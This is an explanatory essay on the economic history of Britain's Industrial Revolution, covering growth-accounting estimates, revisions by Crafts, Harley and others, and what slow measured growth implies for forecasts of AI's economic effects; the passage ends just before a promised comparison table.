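# Slow measured growth in the British Industrial Revolution as an analogy for AI

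## What is the comparison between AI and Britain's Industrial Revolution?

The Industrial Revolution was the shift from an economy of farms, workshops and hand tools to one of machines, factories and coal. It began in Britain, and its classic period runs from about 1760 to 1830. Those years produced many famous inventions, but economic growth was much slower, by current estimates, than economic historians long believed. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2019) put the growth of output per hour worked at 0.29% a year between 1800 and 1830. At that rate, output per hour rises about 9% in thirty years and takes about 240 years to double.

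People debating AI have drawn opposite lessons from the slow measured growth of Britain's Industrial Revolution. Some conclude that a revolution can be well under way while measured growth is still low, so low growth today is weak evidence against AI. Others conclude that even real revolutions take generations, so nobody should expect AI to transform the economy soon.

### What changed before 1830, and what came after

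Cotton spinning changed first. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, a hand-worked machine of the 1760s, let one person spin several threads at once. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) recounts how it made yarn and cloth cheaper. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a spinning machine driven by a water wheel. Cottages could not house it, so spinning moved into factories. Samuel Crompton later combined features of the jenny and the water frame in the "mule". In the 1780s Henry Cort worked out how to refine iron with coal instead of charcoal. Canals carried coal and goods between the growing towns, and Birmingham and Manchester were industrial centres before any railway reached them.

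James Watt patented an improved steam engine in the same year as Arkwright's water frame. According to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), earlier engines of Thomas Newcomen's type burned about 30 pounds of coal to do work that Watt's engine did with 12.5. But Watt's engine still worked at low pressure and burned a great deal of coal. Steam did not supply as much power in Britain as water did until 1830.

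Much of what people associate with the steam age came later still. The first major railway, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track. High-pressure engines, which cut coal use to about 5 pounds for the same work, had served Cornish tin mines from early in the century, but they made economic sense in textile mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s. Productivity growth also picked up late. In Crafts's 2019 estimates, output per hour grew by 1.11% a year from 1830 to 1856 and by 2.06% from 1856 to 1873.

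### What the growth figures measure

Real GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. It can rise simply because more people are working. Britain's real GDP grew by 1.62% a year between 1800 and 1830, or about 62% over the period, but much of that growth came from extra work, as total hours rose by almost half.

Labour productivity, which is real output per worker or per hour worked, corrects for this. The two measures can grow at different rates when the length of the working day changes, but they grew at similar rates from 1800 to 1830. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) puts growth at 0.31% a year for output per worker and 0.29% for output per hour.

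To find out where growth came from, economists use growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into contributions from capital, from labour and from everything else:

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} = \alpha\,\frac{\Delta K}{K} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\Delta L}{L} + \frac{\Delta A}{A}$$

Here Y is real GDP, K is capital (buildings, machines, ships and so on) and L is hours worked. The weight α is capital's share of national income, and labour gets the rest. The last term is the growth of total factor productivity, or TFP: the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. (Some versions of the formula give land a term of its own.)

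For 1800 to 1830, capital grew by 1.59% a year with a share of 0.40, and hours grew by 1.33% with a share of 0.60. So:

$$0.40 \times 1.59 \;+\; 0.60 \times 1.33 \;+\; 0.19 \;=\; 0.64 + 0.80 + 0.19 \;\approx\; 1.62$$

The 0.19 is calculated by subtracting the other two terms from 1.62. Nearly nine-tenths of British growth in these thirty years therefore came from adding hours and capital, and very little from getting more out of each.

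Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides turns this into an account of labour productivity. Capital per hour grew by 1.59 − 1.33 = 0.26% a year. Multiplying that by 0.40 gives the contribution of capital deepening, or growth in the amount of capital each worker has to work with, which is 0.10 points. Adding the 0.19 points from TFP gives the 0.29% of the opening paragraph. Accounts of modern economies often separate out the quality of labour too, as RAND does in discussing AI. Labour quality rises when workers become better educated or more skilled. Crafts tried separating it out for the early 19th century, using years of schooling, and it made virtually no difference.

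TFP is a residual, so it includes the errors in every other number and is an imperfect measure of technology. With land as a separate input and somewhat different weights, Crafts's 2020 paper puts TFP growth at 0.38% a year over the same three decades, which is twice the figure above but still small. New technology also enters the accounts in two ways. A steam engine that a mill owner buys is capital, so part of its effect counts as capital deepening, while cheaper power from better engines counts as TFP. The method can attribute part of recorded growth to steam or to computers after the fact, but, as Crafts warned in 2003, it cannot show how much slower growth would have been without them, since people would have invested in something else.

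The idea of a general-purpose technology is central to the AI debate. It means a technology with many uses that keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam, electricity and computing are the standard examples. Kishtainy contrasts them with a better bread oven, which makes only bakers more productive. Steam was first used to pump water out of mines and later to drive mills, trains and ships, but before 1830 it added only about 0.02 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth.

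### Two arguments from one fact

The more hopeful use of the British case could go by the name of the weak-figures argument. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Between 1800 and 1830 Britain's output per hour grew by only about 0.3% a year.
2. Britain was at that time in the middle of one of the largest economic transformations in history.
3. So a transformation can be under way while productivity growth is weak.
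4. The productivity gains that statisticians can trace to AI are weak so far.
5. So these weak figures do not rule out that AI is transforming the economy.

In a column for the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), the economist Diane Coyle wrote that steam and electricity took decades to show up in official statistics, and that even then the measured gains in income were modest. Coyle argued that it would still be "absurd" to deny that they transformed the economy. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* summarises research which found that steam took nearly 50 years to show up in US productivity figures. The researchers call this pattern a "productivity J-curve", in which the statistics first understate productivity growth and later overstate it.

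The argument responds to people who treat the productivity statistics as conclusive evidence about AI. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder in good times. On that measure, US labour productivity had grown by only 0.2% in a year, which Frey called "hardly suggestive" of something big. Frey also argues separately that AI creates a bottleneck which earlier digital tools largely avoided. But Step 4 is becoming less certain. Syverson (2026) discusses a rise in US productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year. How much of the rise AI has caused is uncertain, but Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible driver the longer the acceleration lasts. If it does last, defenders of AI will have less need of the comparison with Britain to explain slow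 growth.

The more sober use of the case is the slow-diffusion argument. Diffusion means the spread of a technology among users, together with the growth in how much each of them uses it. This argument has the same first step:

1. Between 1800 and 1830 Britain's output per hour grew by only about 0.3% a year.
2. Growth was slow because a general-purpose technology pays off only after people have improved it, invested in the things that go with it and reorganised their work around it.
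3. AI is a general-purpose technology and depends on the same slow work.
4. So AI, like steam, will take decades to raise productivity by much.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made a version of this comparison in *The economic impact of AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). Cowen cited total growth in Britain of about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780 and 2.4% in the best period, 1831 to 1873. (The first figure is an older estimate; the figure in the 2019 accounts is 0.85%.) Cowen attributed the slow growth to bottlenecks. A profitable steel factory may need a railway nearby, a railway needs agreement on the width of the track, and these decisions cannot all be sped up. Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to a half of a percentage point to annual US growth. Rinehart's *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (2026) notes that Britain's real GDP grew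 by 2.3% a year at its strongest, about the pace of the United States between 2000 and 2025. Both writers' figures are for the whole economy and include the effect of population growth, so they are not comparable with the 0.3% for output per hour.

The best-known statement of the slow-diffusion argument relies more on electricity than on steam. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI's large economic effects will take decades. Their main precedent is the American factory, which gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned the whole layout around production lines. In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they say they expect slow effects "even if capabilities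 continue to advance rapidly", because the limits lie outside the technology.

The two arguments are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. The weak-figures argument concerns what weak figures prove, while the slow-diffusion argument is a forecast. Coyle has in effect endorsed both. A year before the column on steam and electricity, Coyle (2024) warned that new technology rarely brings immediate improvements in living standards. The weak-figures argument uses Britain only as a single example of something that can happen, so it would hold even if AI were nothing like steam. The slow-diffusion argument depends on AI resembling steam in whatever made steam slow to spread, which is a much stronger claim and harder to establish.

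Both camps use Crafts's numbers, but Crafts drew a different conclusion from them. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised technological progress in the long run but did little for productivity in the short run. AI might do the same if it makes research more productive. On this reading, the years before 1830 matter mostly for what they made possible later.

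The same decades are also cited in a related dispute over whether new machines hold down wages. Slow growth matters there too, because wages have little room to rise when output per worker barely grows. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) uses the low productivity figures to make this argument against pessimists, and also cites bad harvests and the debts of the Napoleonic Wars.

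### Where AI could break the comparison

AI might spread faster than steam did. Crafts estimated in 2003 that the main boost to productivity from steam came about 80 years after Watt's engine, while electricity's came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. Computers were quicker again. Kishtainy extends the comparison to AI and expects its effects to be felt sooner than those of earlier general-purpose technologies, though perhaps without the spectacular growth that enthusiasts foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that new technologies are really spreading faster. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a survey in which 40% of US adults were using generative AI by August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Diffusion can look much slower when measured by hours of use than by number of users.

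AI also reaches its users through software-only deployment, which means delivering a technology over existing computers and networks, with no new machine at the user's site. A Lancashire mill owner who wanted steam power in 1830 paid about £60 for each horsepower of engine and then had to buy coal to run it, whereas a firm that wants to use a language model opens an account. AI's heavy machinery is in data centres, and Syverson notes that by 2025 AI infrastructure was "unmissable" in the national investment statistics. But the supplier builds it once for many customers, while every mill needed its own engine.

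How much this matters depends on what slowed Britain's growth. Software avoids most of the delay if the main cause was expensive, coal-hungry engines that each user had to buy and install, but it may avoid little if the main cause was the years people needed to reorganize their work. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, the economic historian Brad DeLong argues that reorganization is the constraint for AI, because algorithms and computing power are abundant while managers' willingness to replace old routines with ones built around the new tools is scarce.

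## How fast did Britain grow between 1760 and 1830, and how do we know?

Nobody measured Britain's GDP during the Industrial Revolution. Historians estimated it much later from tax returns, farm accounts, shipping records and prices, and their estimates have changed a great deal. In 1981 the best available figures put growth between 1801 and 1830 at 2.7% a year for real GDP and 1.3% for total factor productivity (TFP), so anyone comparing a new technology with the Industrial Revolution at that time would have thought of it as a boom. By 2019 the estimates for the same period had fallen to 1.62% and 0.19%.

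### Adding up output without national accounts

Economists can calculate GDP by adding up what everyone earned, what everyone spent or what every industry produced, and in principle the three totals agree. For the years before 1830, historians now rely mainly on the production method. This work is fairly recent. Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, notes that Angus Maddison's 2001 world dataset still contained a lot of "guesstimation" for the years before 1870.

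The British series in use today comes from a team led by Stephen Broadberry, who published it in 2015. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022) explains how they built it. For crops they multiplied acreage by yield, taking yields after 1720 from a large sample of farmers' account books, and they treated livestock in a similar way. For industry they added some new series to an index that Crafts and Harley had published in 1992. For services they used stand-ins, with tonnage and distance for shipping, tax revenue for government, and the speed at which money changed hands for finance. They assumed that housing and domestic service grew at the same rate as population, which rules out any growth per head in those two sectors.

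To combine the series, historians give each industry a weight, normally its share of value added (the value of its output less the materials it bought). The weights matter most when one industry grows far faster than the rest, as cotton did. Take an invented country that makes only cotton cloth and leather goods. Over thirty years its cotton output grows tenfold and its leather output by 35%. If cotton made up 5% of the economy at the start, then total output at the end, as a multiple of its starting level, is

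$$0.05 \times 10 \;+\; 0.95 \times 1.35 \;\approx\; 1.78$$

which is growth of a little under 2% a year. Now suppose a historian mistakenly gives cotton a weight of 10%:

$$0.10 \times 10 \;+\; 0.90 \times 1.35 \;\approx\; 2.22$$

Growth is now 2.7% a year, although the figures for cotton and leather are exactly the same.

Even correct weights depend on the year they come from, because goods made by new machines become cheaper. According to Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, the relative price of a standard piece of calico fell by about four-fifths between the early 1780s and the late 1820s. If cotton's relative price falls that far in the invented country, valuing output in both years at the final prices gives growth of only 1.2% a year, because cotton counts for less. Neither answer is wrong, so Broadberry's team used several sets of weights. They started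 from a table of what each industry produced and bought in 1841, projected the shares backwards at intervals of roughly fifty years, and joined the periods into one series.

### How the estimates came down

In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole became the first to apply national accounting to the period. They estimated the incomes of workers and property owners in benchmark years and calculated growth from one benchmark to the next. According to a review of their book, *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, their sources were thin. They based labour incomes on census data, but the data on occupations were poor before 1841, so they extrapolated from later figures for the first three benchmarks of the nineteenth century. They based property incomes on income-tax assessments, which cover only 1799 to 1815 and the years after 1842. Deane and Cole warned readers at length that the results were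 approximate.

Deane and Cole's method gives income in each year's money, which a price index must then convert into real output. The choice of index mattered especially because prices were very high during the Napoleonic Wars and fell afterwards. Suppose money income rises by half over thirty years. If prices fall by 10%, real income grows by 1.7% a year, but if the historian uses an index in which prices fall by a third, real income appears to grow by 2.7% a year. Crafts attributes their overestimate of growth in the early 19th century to an inappropriate price index.

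In 1981 Charles Feinstein used Deane and Cole's overestimate of output growth to calculate productivity growth. He set their figure of 2.7% a year for 1801 to 1830 against new estimates of capital and labour, which both grew by 1.4% a year. That left 1.3 points for TFP. Feinstein admitted that the capital figures depended on "conjecture and speculation", as Antràs and Voth (2003) recall in *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British industrial revolution*, but the output figures turned out to be the bigger problem.

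The estimates for industry were revised first. In 1982 Harley's *British Industrialization Before 1841* replaced earlier indices of industrial production, including Walther Hoffmann's from 1955. Hoffmann had no figures for many trades and in effect assumed that they grew at the average rate of the others. That average included cotton and iron, so this doubled their weights from about 6% to about 12% each, much as in the invented example. Between 1770 and 1815 cotton output rose by about 2,200%, while most trades grew by between 40% and 200%, so an error in cotton's weight had a large effect. Harley's estimate of industrial growth was about a third lower than those in the earlier indices.

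Slower growth also implies that the economy was larger to begin with, since estimates of its later size have barely changed. In *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, the historian E. A. Wrigley points out that this has been true of estimates for the mid-19th century since Deane and Cole. Harley therefore concluded that industrial output in the mid-18th century was nearly twice as high as historians had assumed. For GDP, cutting growth from 2.7% to 1.62% a year over thirty years, with the final level unchanged, raises the starting level by about 37%. Britain was fairly prosperous and industrial before the famous machines arrived. In the estimates that Harley cites, manufacturing already employed about 40% of working men by the middle of the 18th century.

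In 1985 Crafts re-estimated national output using new series for agriculture, industry and services. No national figures existed for farm output, so he inferred it from demand, using population, incomes and food prices to estimate how much food people would have bought. He assumed that a 10% rise in the relative price of food cut consumption by about 8%. He checked the result by adjusting farm incomes for farm prices. Robert Allen later estimated farm output directly from volumes and prices, and found a similar increase between 1700 and 1850. In Crafts's 1985 figures, GDP grew by 2.0% a year between 1801 and 1831 and TFP by 0.7%.

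Crafts and Harley had reached similar conclusions independently. In 1992 they published joint estimates that lowered GDP growth to 1.9% and TFP growth to 0.35%. They also accepted R. V. Jackson's finding that Crafts had made a mistake in the figures for commerce. Part of the halving of TFP growth came from a change in method. Antràs and Voth show that leaving out land as a separate input and giving capital a larger weight lowered TFP growth by 0.15 percentage points, so the three-input method of 1985 would have given 0.5%.

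The Crafts-Harley view is that British growth before 1830 was much slower than people had believed, and that the large productivity gains came in a few industries, mainly cotton and iron. In this account, the movement of workers from farming into industry was what made the period exceptional.

### A check from wages, rents and profits

All of these TFP estimates start from output. Antràs and Voth instead looked at what workers, landlords and owners of capital received. If a country produces more from the same labour, capital and land, somebody must be earning more from them. Write w, r and q for the real payment to each unit of labour (L), capital (K) and land (T). Then national income is

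$$Y = wL + rK + qT$$

Taking growth rates and moving the growth of the three inputs to the left gives

$$g_Y - s_L g_L - s_K g_K - s_T g_T \;=\; s_L g_w + s_K g_r + s_T g_q$$

where each g is a growth rate and each s is a share of national income. The left side is TFP growth, as growth accounting defines it. The right side contains only payments and income shares, so historians can calculate it without knowing how much cloth or coal the country produced.

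For wages, Antràs and Voth used a series by Feinstein that covers 24 occupations or industries, which employed four out of five British workers in 1851. Rents came from work by Gregory Clark. The return to capital was harder, because good data on private loan rates do not exist. They combined the prices of buildings and machinery, rates of depreciation and the interest on government bonds, having checked that the rates on mortgages and charities' investments moved broadly in line with the bonds. For 1800 to 1830 the real payment to labour rose by 0.34% a year, to capital by 0.82% and to land by 0.87%. With income shares of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15:

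$$0.50 \times 0.34 \;+\; 0.35 \times 0.82 \;+\; 0.15 \times 0.87 \;\approx\; 0.59$$

Their preferred version uses a price index for the whole economy and counts indirect taxes as another claim on output. It gives TFP growth of 0.27% a year for 1770 to 1800 and 0.54% for 1800 to 1830. Other plausible income shares put the later figure between 0.45% and 0.54%, and a different series for rents raised it by 0.13 points, to about 0.67%. All these estimates are well below Feinstein's 1.3%. Clark's own calculation from wages, rents and returns to capital is closer, at 1.0% for 1800 to 1830, but it uses a different wage series and measures the cost of capital differently.

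Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, treats this work as confirmation by an independent procedure. The data are indeed largely independent, but the theory is shared. Both methods assume competitive markets and constant returns to scale, and Antràs and Voth acknowledge that failures of those assumptions would bias both results equally. They may also have missed income that went to entrepreneurs for their ideas and management, in which case their figure is too low. (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson later built a model of English productivity that also starts from wages.)

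The check supported Crafts and Harley's estimates less well for the decades after 1830. Their 1992 figures showed TFP growth rising to 0.8% a year between 1831 and 1860, while Antràs and Voth found that it slowed from the previous thirty years, to 0.33%. The more recent accounts put it at 0.46% for 1830 to 1856.

### The old and new figures side by side

Broadberry's team lowered the growth estimate for 1800 to 1830 a little further. Their series is only partly an independent test of the Crafts-Harley view because it includes the Crafts-Harley industrial index, but much of its evidence on farming is new. In 2019 Crafts used the series and revised estimates of capital and hours worked to recalculate the growth accounts. The table compares the results with those of the early 1980s, in per cent a year.

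| Estimates | Period | Real GDP | Capital | Labour | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early 1980s | 1761–1800 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Early 1980s | 1801–1830 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Early 1980s | 1831–1860 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Early 1980s | 1856–1873 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 2019 | 1760–1780 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.86 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
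| 2019 | 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 2019 | 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 1.59 | 1.33 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 2019 | 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 3.00 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 2019 | 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 0.32 | 2.06 | 1.34 |

Labour means hours worked, except in the early-1980s estimates for the years before 1856, where it means the number of workers. Labour productivity is therefore output per worker in those rows and output per hour in the others.

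The new accounts give lower TFP growth for 1801 to 1830 almost entirely because they give lower GDP growth. Their estimate of annual GDP growth is 1.08 percentage points below the old one, and their estimate of TFP growth, the residual, is 1.11 points lower. The combined contribution of capital and labour barely changed, from 1.40 points a year to 1.43.

The timing of TFP growth changed too. In Feinstein's older figures, it jumped to 1.3% a year in 1801 to 1830, as Watt's engine and the spinning mule were spreading, and then slowed. In the new figures, it rises from 0.19% to 0.46% in 1830 to 1856, and reaches 1.34% only in 1856 to 1873, about half a century later than Feinstein found. Growth between 1830 and 1856 also had a different main source from the growth that followed. Capital deepening contributed 0.65 points of the 1.11% annual rise in output per hour, more than TFP did.

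Broadberry puts average growth in GDP per head at 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870. GDP per head grew slightly more slowly in the first half of the 19th century than in the fifty years after the Black Death. But incomes rose in the 14th century because so many people had died that the survivors had more land and capital each, whereas 19th-century incomes rose while the population was growing very fast. Broadberry argues that the Industrial Revolution was distinctive because years of shrinking income per head became rarer and milder.

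### How reliable the hours are

Measuring output per hour depends on a count of hours worked, which Crafts calls "not very reliable". Factory records cover only a small part of the workforce. Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, instead used testimony from criminal trials in London and the north of England, where witnesses routinely mentioned what they had been doing when they saw the crime. If people sleep for eight hours, and 45% of witnesses were at work during the other sixteen, then people worked an average of 7 hours and 12 minutes a day, counting days off. Because crimes do not occur evenly around the clock, Voth gave extra weight to the times of day with few reports.

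On this evidence, the average man worked 2,576 hours a year around 1760, 3,328 around 1800 and 3,356 around 1830. Voth gives 23% as the most likely rise over the whole period, but these averages imply 30%, as does his estimate that longer hours added 0.38% a year to labour input. Weighting the witnesses by sector reduces the estimated rise to about 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in annual hours runs from 138 to 1,422.

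Nearly all of the increase in hours came before 1800. Crafts notes in the 2019 paper that using Voth's estimates for 1760 to 1800, in place of the series in the table, would make productivity growth negative, so doubts about hours in those years tend to lower estimates of productivity growth. After 1800 the most likely change in hours is close to zero, but the sample for 1830 has only 194 witnesses, so the true change between 1800 and 1830 could be anything from a fall of 603 hours to a rise of 659, or between 0.6% and 0.7% a year in either direction. An error of that size would be about twice the estimated growth of output per hour. The table's figure of 0.29% can support the claim that growth was slow, but it is not reliable to two decimal places.

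### Trades that left few records

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson made a broader criticism in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990), a working paper that became a well-known article in 1992. They argued that the new national totals had very wide margins of error and probably understated growth. The weights in those totals depended on tables of occupations, which relied mainly on burial records and recorded women's and children's work badly. Peter Lindert, who had helped to compile the tables, warned that the margin of error could reach 60% even for large groups such as industry or commerce. The industrial sample left out food processing, metal wares, distilling, furniture, coachmaking, chemicals and engineering. Estimates differed even for coal, where the output figures that Crafts used for 1750 to 1815 were 14% to 24% below those of another historian, Michael Flinn.

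Wide margins of error could make the growth estimates too high or too low. Berg and Hudson argued that the estimates were too low because new industries often began in small workshops, which left few records, and because Crafts had assumed that productivity rose no faster in services than in industry. They also objected that national accounts could fail to show a fundamental transformation even if every figure were right.

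In *A Plea for Errors*, Feinstein and Thomas argue that every historical series should carry a formal margin of error, which researchers can calculate from judgments about the reliability of each component. They work through Hoffmann's industrial index as an example. Most of the growth rates in this debate have no such margin.

Simple arithmetic helps to show how large the bias would have to be. Suppose that badly recorded trades made up a quarter of the economy. To bring GDP growth for 1800 to 1830 back up from 1.62% to 2.7%, those trades would have needed to grow about 4.3 points a year faster than the estimates allow. If the estimates had them growing at the national average, their output would have had to rise more than fivefold in thirty years. Some trades may have managed that, but it is hard to believe of a quarter of the economy. The evidence from wages and rents points the same way.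 Rapid gains in unrecorded workshops should have raised somebody's real income, even if nobody wrote down what the workshops made, and Antràs and Voth found only modest increases. (Unmeasured improvements in quality and new goods are a separate problem, because price indices can miss those as well.)

Berg and Hudson objected that Crafts had no direct evidence on transport or finance. The current series, by Broadberry's team, has indicators for both, but it still relies on the assumption about housing and domestic service.

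### Temin's test from exports

Historians have had more success disputing the claim that progress was concentrated in cotton and iron than the claim that total growth was slow. Temin (1997), in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, tested the first claim against trade data. Countries tend to export what they make relatively well. If British productivity had risen in only a few industries, those industries should have come to dominate exports, and Britain should have started to import most other manufactured goods from countries where they had become relatively cheap. Yet Britain kept exporting most kinds of manufactures, from pottery to soap, and Temin concluded that many industries must have been improving.

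Harley and Crafts (2000), in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, replied with a computer model of Britain trading with the rest of the world. Its central feature is diminishing returns in farming, which made additional food from British land increasingly expensive as the population grew. Harley later explained the mechanism more simply. The population rose about two and a quarter times between 1770 and 1840, so Britain needed far more imported food. Cotton exports grew enormously, but cotton prices fell so sharply that the earnings could not pay for all the food imports. Older industries therefore also exported more, even though their methods had not improved.

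The working version of the model assumes no technical progress in traded manufactures other than textiles and metals. Exports of these goods still rise 2.3-fold between 1770 and 1841, close to the actual 2.1-fold rise. Without diminishing returns in farming, they rise only 1.2-fold. The model does much worse on metals, where exports rise 31-fold against an actual 4.5-fold. Harley concedes that the assumptions about how readily buyers switch between goods are not statistical estimates, although other plausible values made little difference.

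So Temin's export data do not refute the Crafts-Harley view. But progress could still have been broad, even though a model can reproduce some of the trade pattern without it. Pereira (2010), in *Localized or Generalized Growth*, found statistical breaks in the growth of most British industries during the period, with growth speeding up in most of them, and took this as evidence against a revolution confined to cotton and iron. Progress may well have been broader than Crafts and Harley thought. If so, most of it must have been modest, because the growth of wages, rents and profits limits how large the total productivity gain across all industries could have been.

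## Did the statistics miss growth that really took place?

The claim that the growth figures hide a revolution can mean either that some growth was never counted, or that statisticians counted it but it occurred in too small a part of the economy to raise the total much. Joel Mokyr's *Editor's Introduction* to a collection of essays on the Industrial Revolution gives an example of the second: patents and cotton output grew much faster than national income.

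The revised British estimates would be wrong only if they missed growth that took place. Checking them against wages, rents and profits can only partly rule this out, because Antràs and Voth also needed price indices to convert money incomes into real ones.

### How better and cheaper goods escape the count

If a price index overstates inflation by one percentage point a year, real GDP growth comes out one point too low. (Historians who add up quantities at fixed prices get a measure with the same weaknesses.)

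Cotton yarn shows how statistics can miss improvements in quality. Spinners grade yarn by number, and a higher number means a finer thread. According to Harley's *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution*, no. 100 yarn sold for 532 pence a pound in the late 1780s, about 16 times the 33 pence paid for no. 18 yarn. A historian who measures cotton output by weight will miss the gain when spinners switch from coarse yarn to fine.

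New goods cause a different error when a price index adds them late. Harley's prices for no. 100 yarn begin in the late 1780s and fall by four-fifths, to 104 pence, by the late 1790s. An index that first included this fine yarn in 1800 would miss that fall. Modern statisticians made the same mistake with cars, which the US consumer price index left out until 1935 (Bresnahan and Gordon 1996, *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*). By one estimate, the price of cars, adjusted for quality and general inflation, fell by roughly 5% a year between 1906 and 1940.

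An index can also understate the benefit when an existing good gets cheaper. Take a household that spends nine-tenths of its budget on food and a tenth on cloth, and let the price of cloth fall by 80%. If the household went on buying the same amounts, its cost of living would fall by 8%. But people buy more of what becomes cheap. If this household keeps spending a tenth of its budget on cloth, and so ends up with five times as much, the cost of reaching its old standard of living falls by

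$$1 - 0.2^{\,0.1} \;\approx\; 15\%$$

Broadberry's team reduced this last error by using several sets of weights. Changing the weights does nothing about finer thread or late arrivals.

### Nordhaus and the price of light

The best-known attempt to measure what price indices miss is a study of artificial light by the economist William Nordhaus. People buy candles and kerosene for the light they give, so Nordhaus set out to price the light itself. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes some of his experiments. He burned 20 pounds of wood, which lasted three hours, and measured the firelight with a light meter. He then measured the light from a Roman oil lamp filled with sesame oil. An eggcup of oil burned all day and gave a brighter light than the wood.

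Measurements like these gave a cost per lumen-hour, a unit that measures light the same way whether it comes from a campfire or a fluorescent bulb. Bresnahan and Gordon report that a given amount of light for an hour cost one three-hundredth as much in 1992 as in 1800, before adjusting for inflation. Nordhaus compared this with a conventional index based on the price of the energy that lamps use. The true price fell by 3.6% a year relative to that index, which compounds to a factor of about 900 over 192 years.

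Nordhaus then made a more speculative calculation for the whole economy. He sorted goods into three groups, ranging from those that had barely changed, such as food eaten at home, to those that technology had transformed, such as transport and medical care. He then guessed the yearly error for each group. Official data showed US real wages rising 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. With Nordhaus's low estimate of the error, the rise was 40-fold, and with his high estimate it was 190-fold. Official figures would then have understated growth by about 0.6 or 1.4 percentage points a year.

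The economist Charles Hulten objected by working backwards from American disposable income in 1991, which was about $17,200 a head. Dividing that by 13 gives an income of $1,300 for 1800, in 1991 dollars. Dividing by 40 gives $430, and by 190 gives $90, or about 25 cents a day. Bresnahan and Gordon thought such figures "strain credulity". They also pointed out that someone living in 1800 would have valued modern goods differently from someone who had grown up with them.

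Most of the increase in how much light a worker could buy came after 1830. In the age of tallow candles, 60 hours of work bought enough candles to burn one for 2 hours and 20 minutes every evening for a year. In 1900 the same work bought ten days of continuous light from an electric bulb a hundred times as bright, or about 28 times as much light. By the early 1990s it bought 52 years of light from such a bulb, a further gain of about 1,900 times. Gas, kerosene and Edison's bulb all contributed to the 28-fold gain before 1900, so the gain before 1830 must have been smaller.

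Light was also a modest part of spending. Econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018) puts it at about 4% of a middle-class urban household's income in 1800. Even if the index had already been missing 3.6% a year by then, the error in the growth of that household's real spending would have been about 0.14 percentage points a year (0.04 × 3.6).

### The dispute over cotton prices

Cotton is a more promising place to look for missing growth, because its price fell so far during the period. In the 1990s the economic historian Javier Cuenca Esteban built a new series of textile prices from incomplete data and asked whether British growth rates needed revising again. By his estimate, the price of cotton cloth fell by nearly two thirds between 1770 and 1815, while the general cost of living almost doubled. Relative to other prices, cloth fell to less than a fifth of its 1770 level.

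Harley used the account books of cotton firms and found a slower fall in prices. Harley's deflated price for a standard piece of printing calico fell from 49.0 shillings in 1782–85 to 19.5 in 1811–15, about 40% of the earlier price. The later starting date does not seem to explain the difference, since the price of coarse yarn hardly changed between 1769 and the early 1780s.

The accounts also show why the price of cloth fell more slowly than the price of yarn. Of the 49.0 shillings in 1782–85, raw cotton made up 11.4, spinning 31.5 and weaving 6.1. By 1796–1800 the cost of spinning had dropped to 8.2 shillings, but the cost of weaving had risen to 10.9, because weaving had no new technology until the 1820s and demand for weavers was strong. Inferring the price of cloth from the price of yarn would therefore exaggerate the fall.

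Cuenca Esteban replied in *Factory costs, market prices, and Indian calicos* (1999), discussing the difference between factory costs and full market prices from 1779 to 1798 and the price of calicoes that the East India Company imported. The first issue could matter a good deal, because if Harley's early figures left out part of what buyers paid, cloth was more expensive at the start, and its price fell further, than those figures suggest.

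The choice between Cuenca Esteban's and Harley's cotton prices matters less for national growth than for the history of cotton. Cuenca Esteban's prices fall by a factor about 2.2 times as large as Harley's, which is an extra 2.6% a year over thirty years. If cotton made up 5% of the economy, the faster fall would add about 0.13 percentage points to annual GDP growth.

### Would the missing growth restore the old figures?

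Revisions cut the estimate of GDP growth for 1800 to 1830 from 2.7% to 1.62% a year, so the new estimate would have to be 1.08 percentage points too low for the old one to be right. The table compares that gap with the errors discussed so far, and with an invented case in which a tenth of the economy improved as fast as lighting did over the long run.

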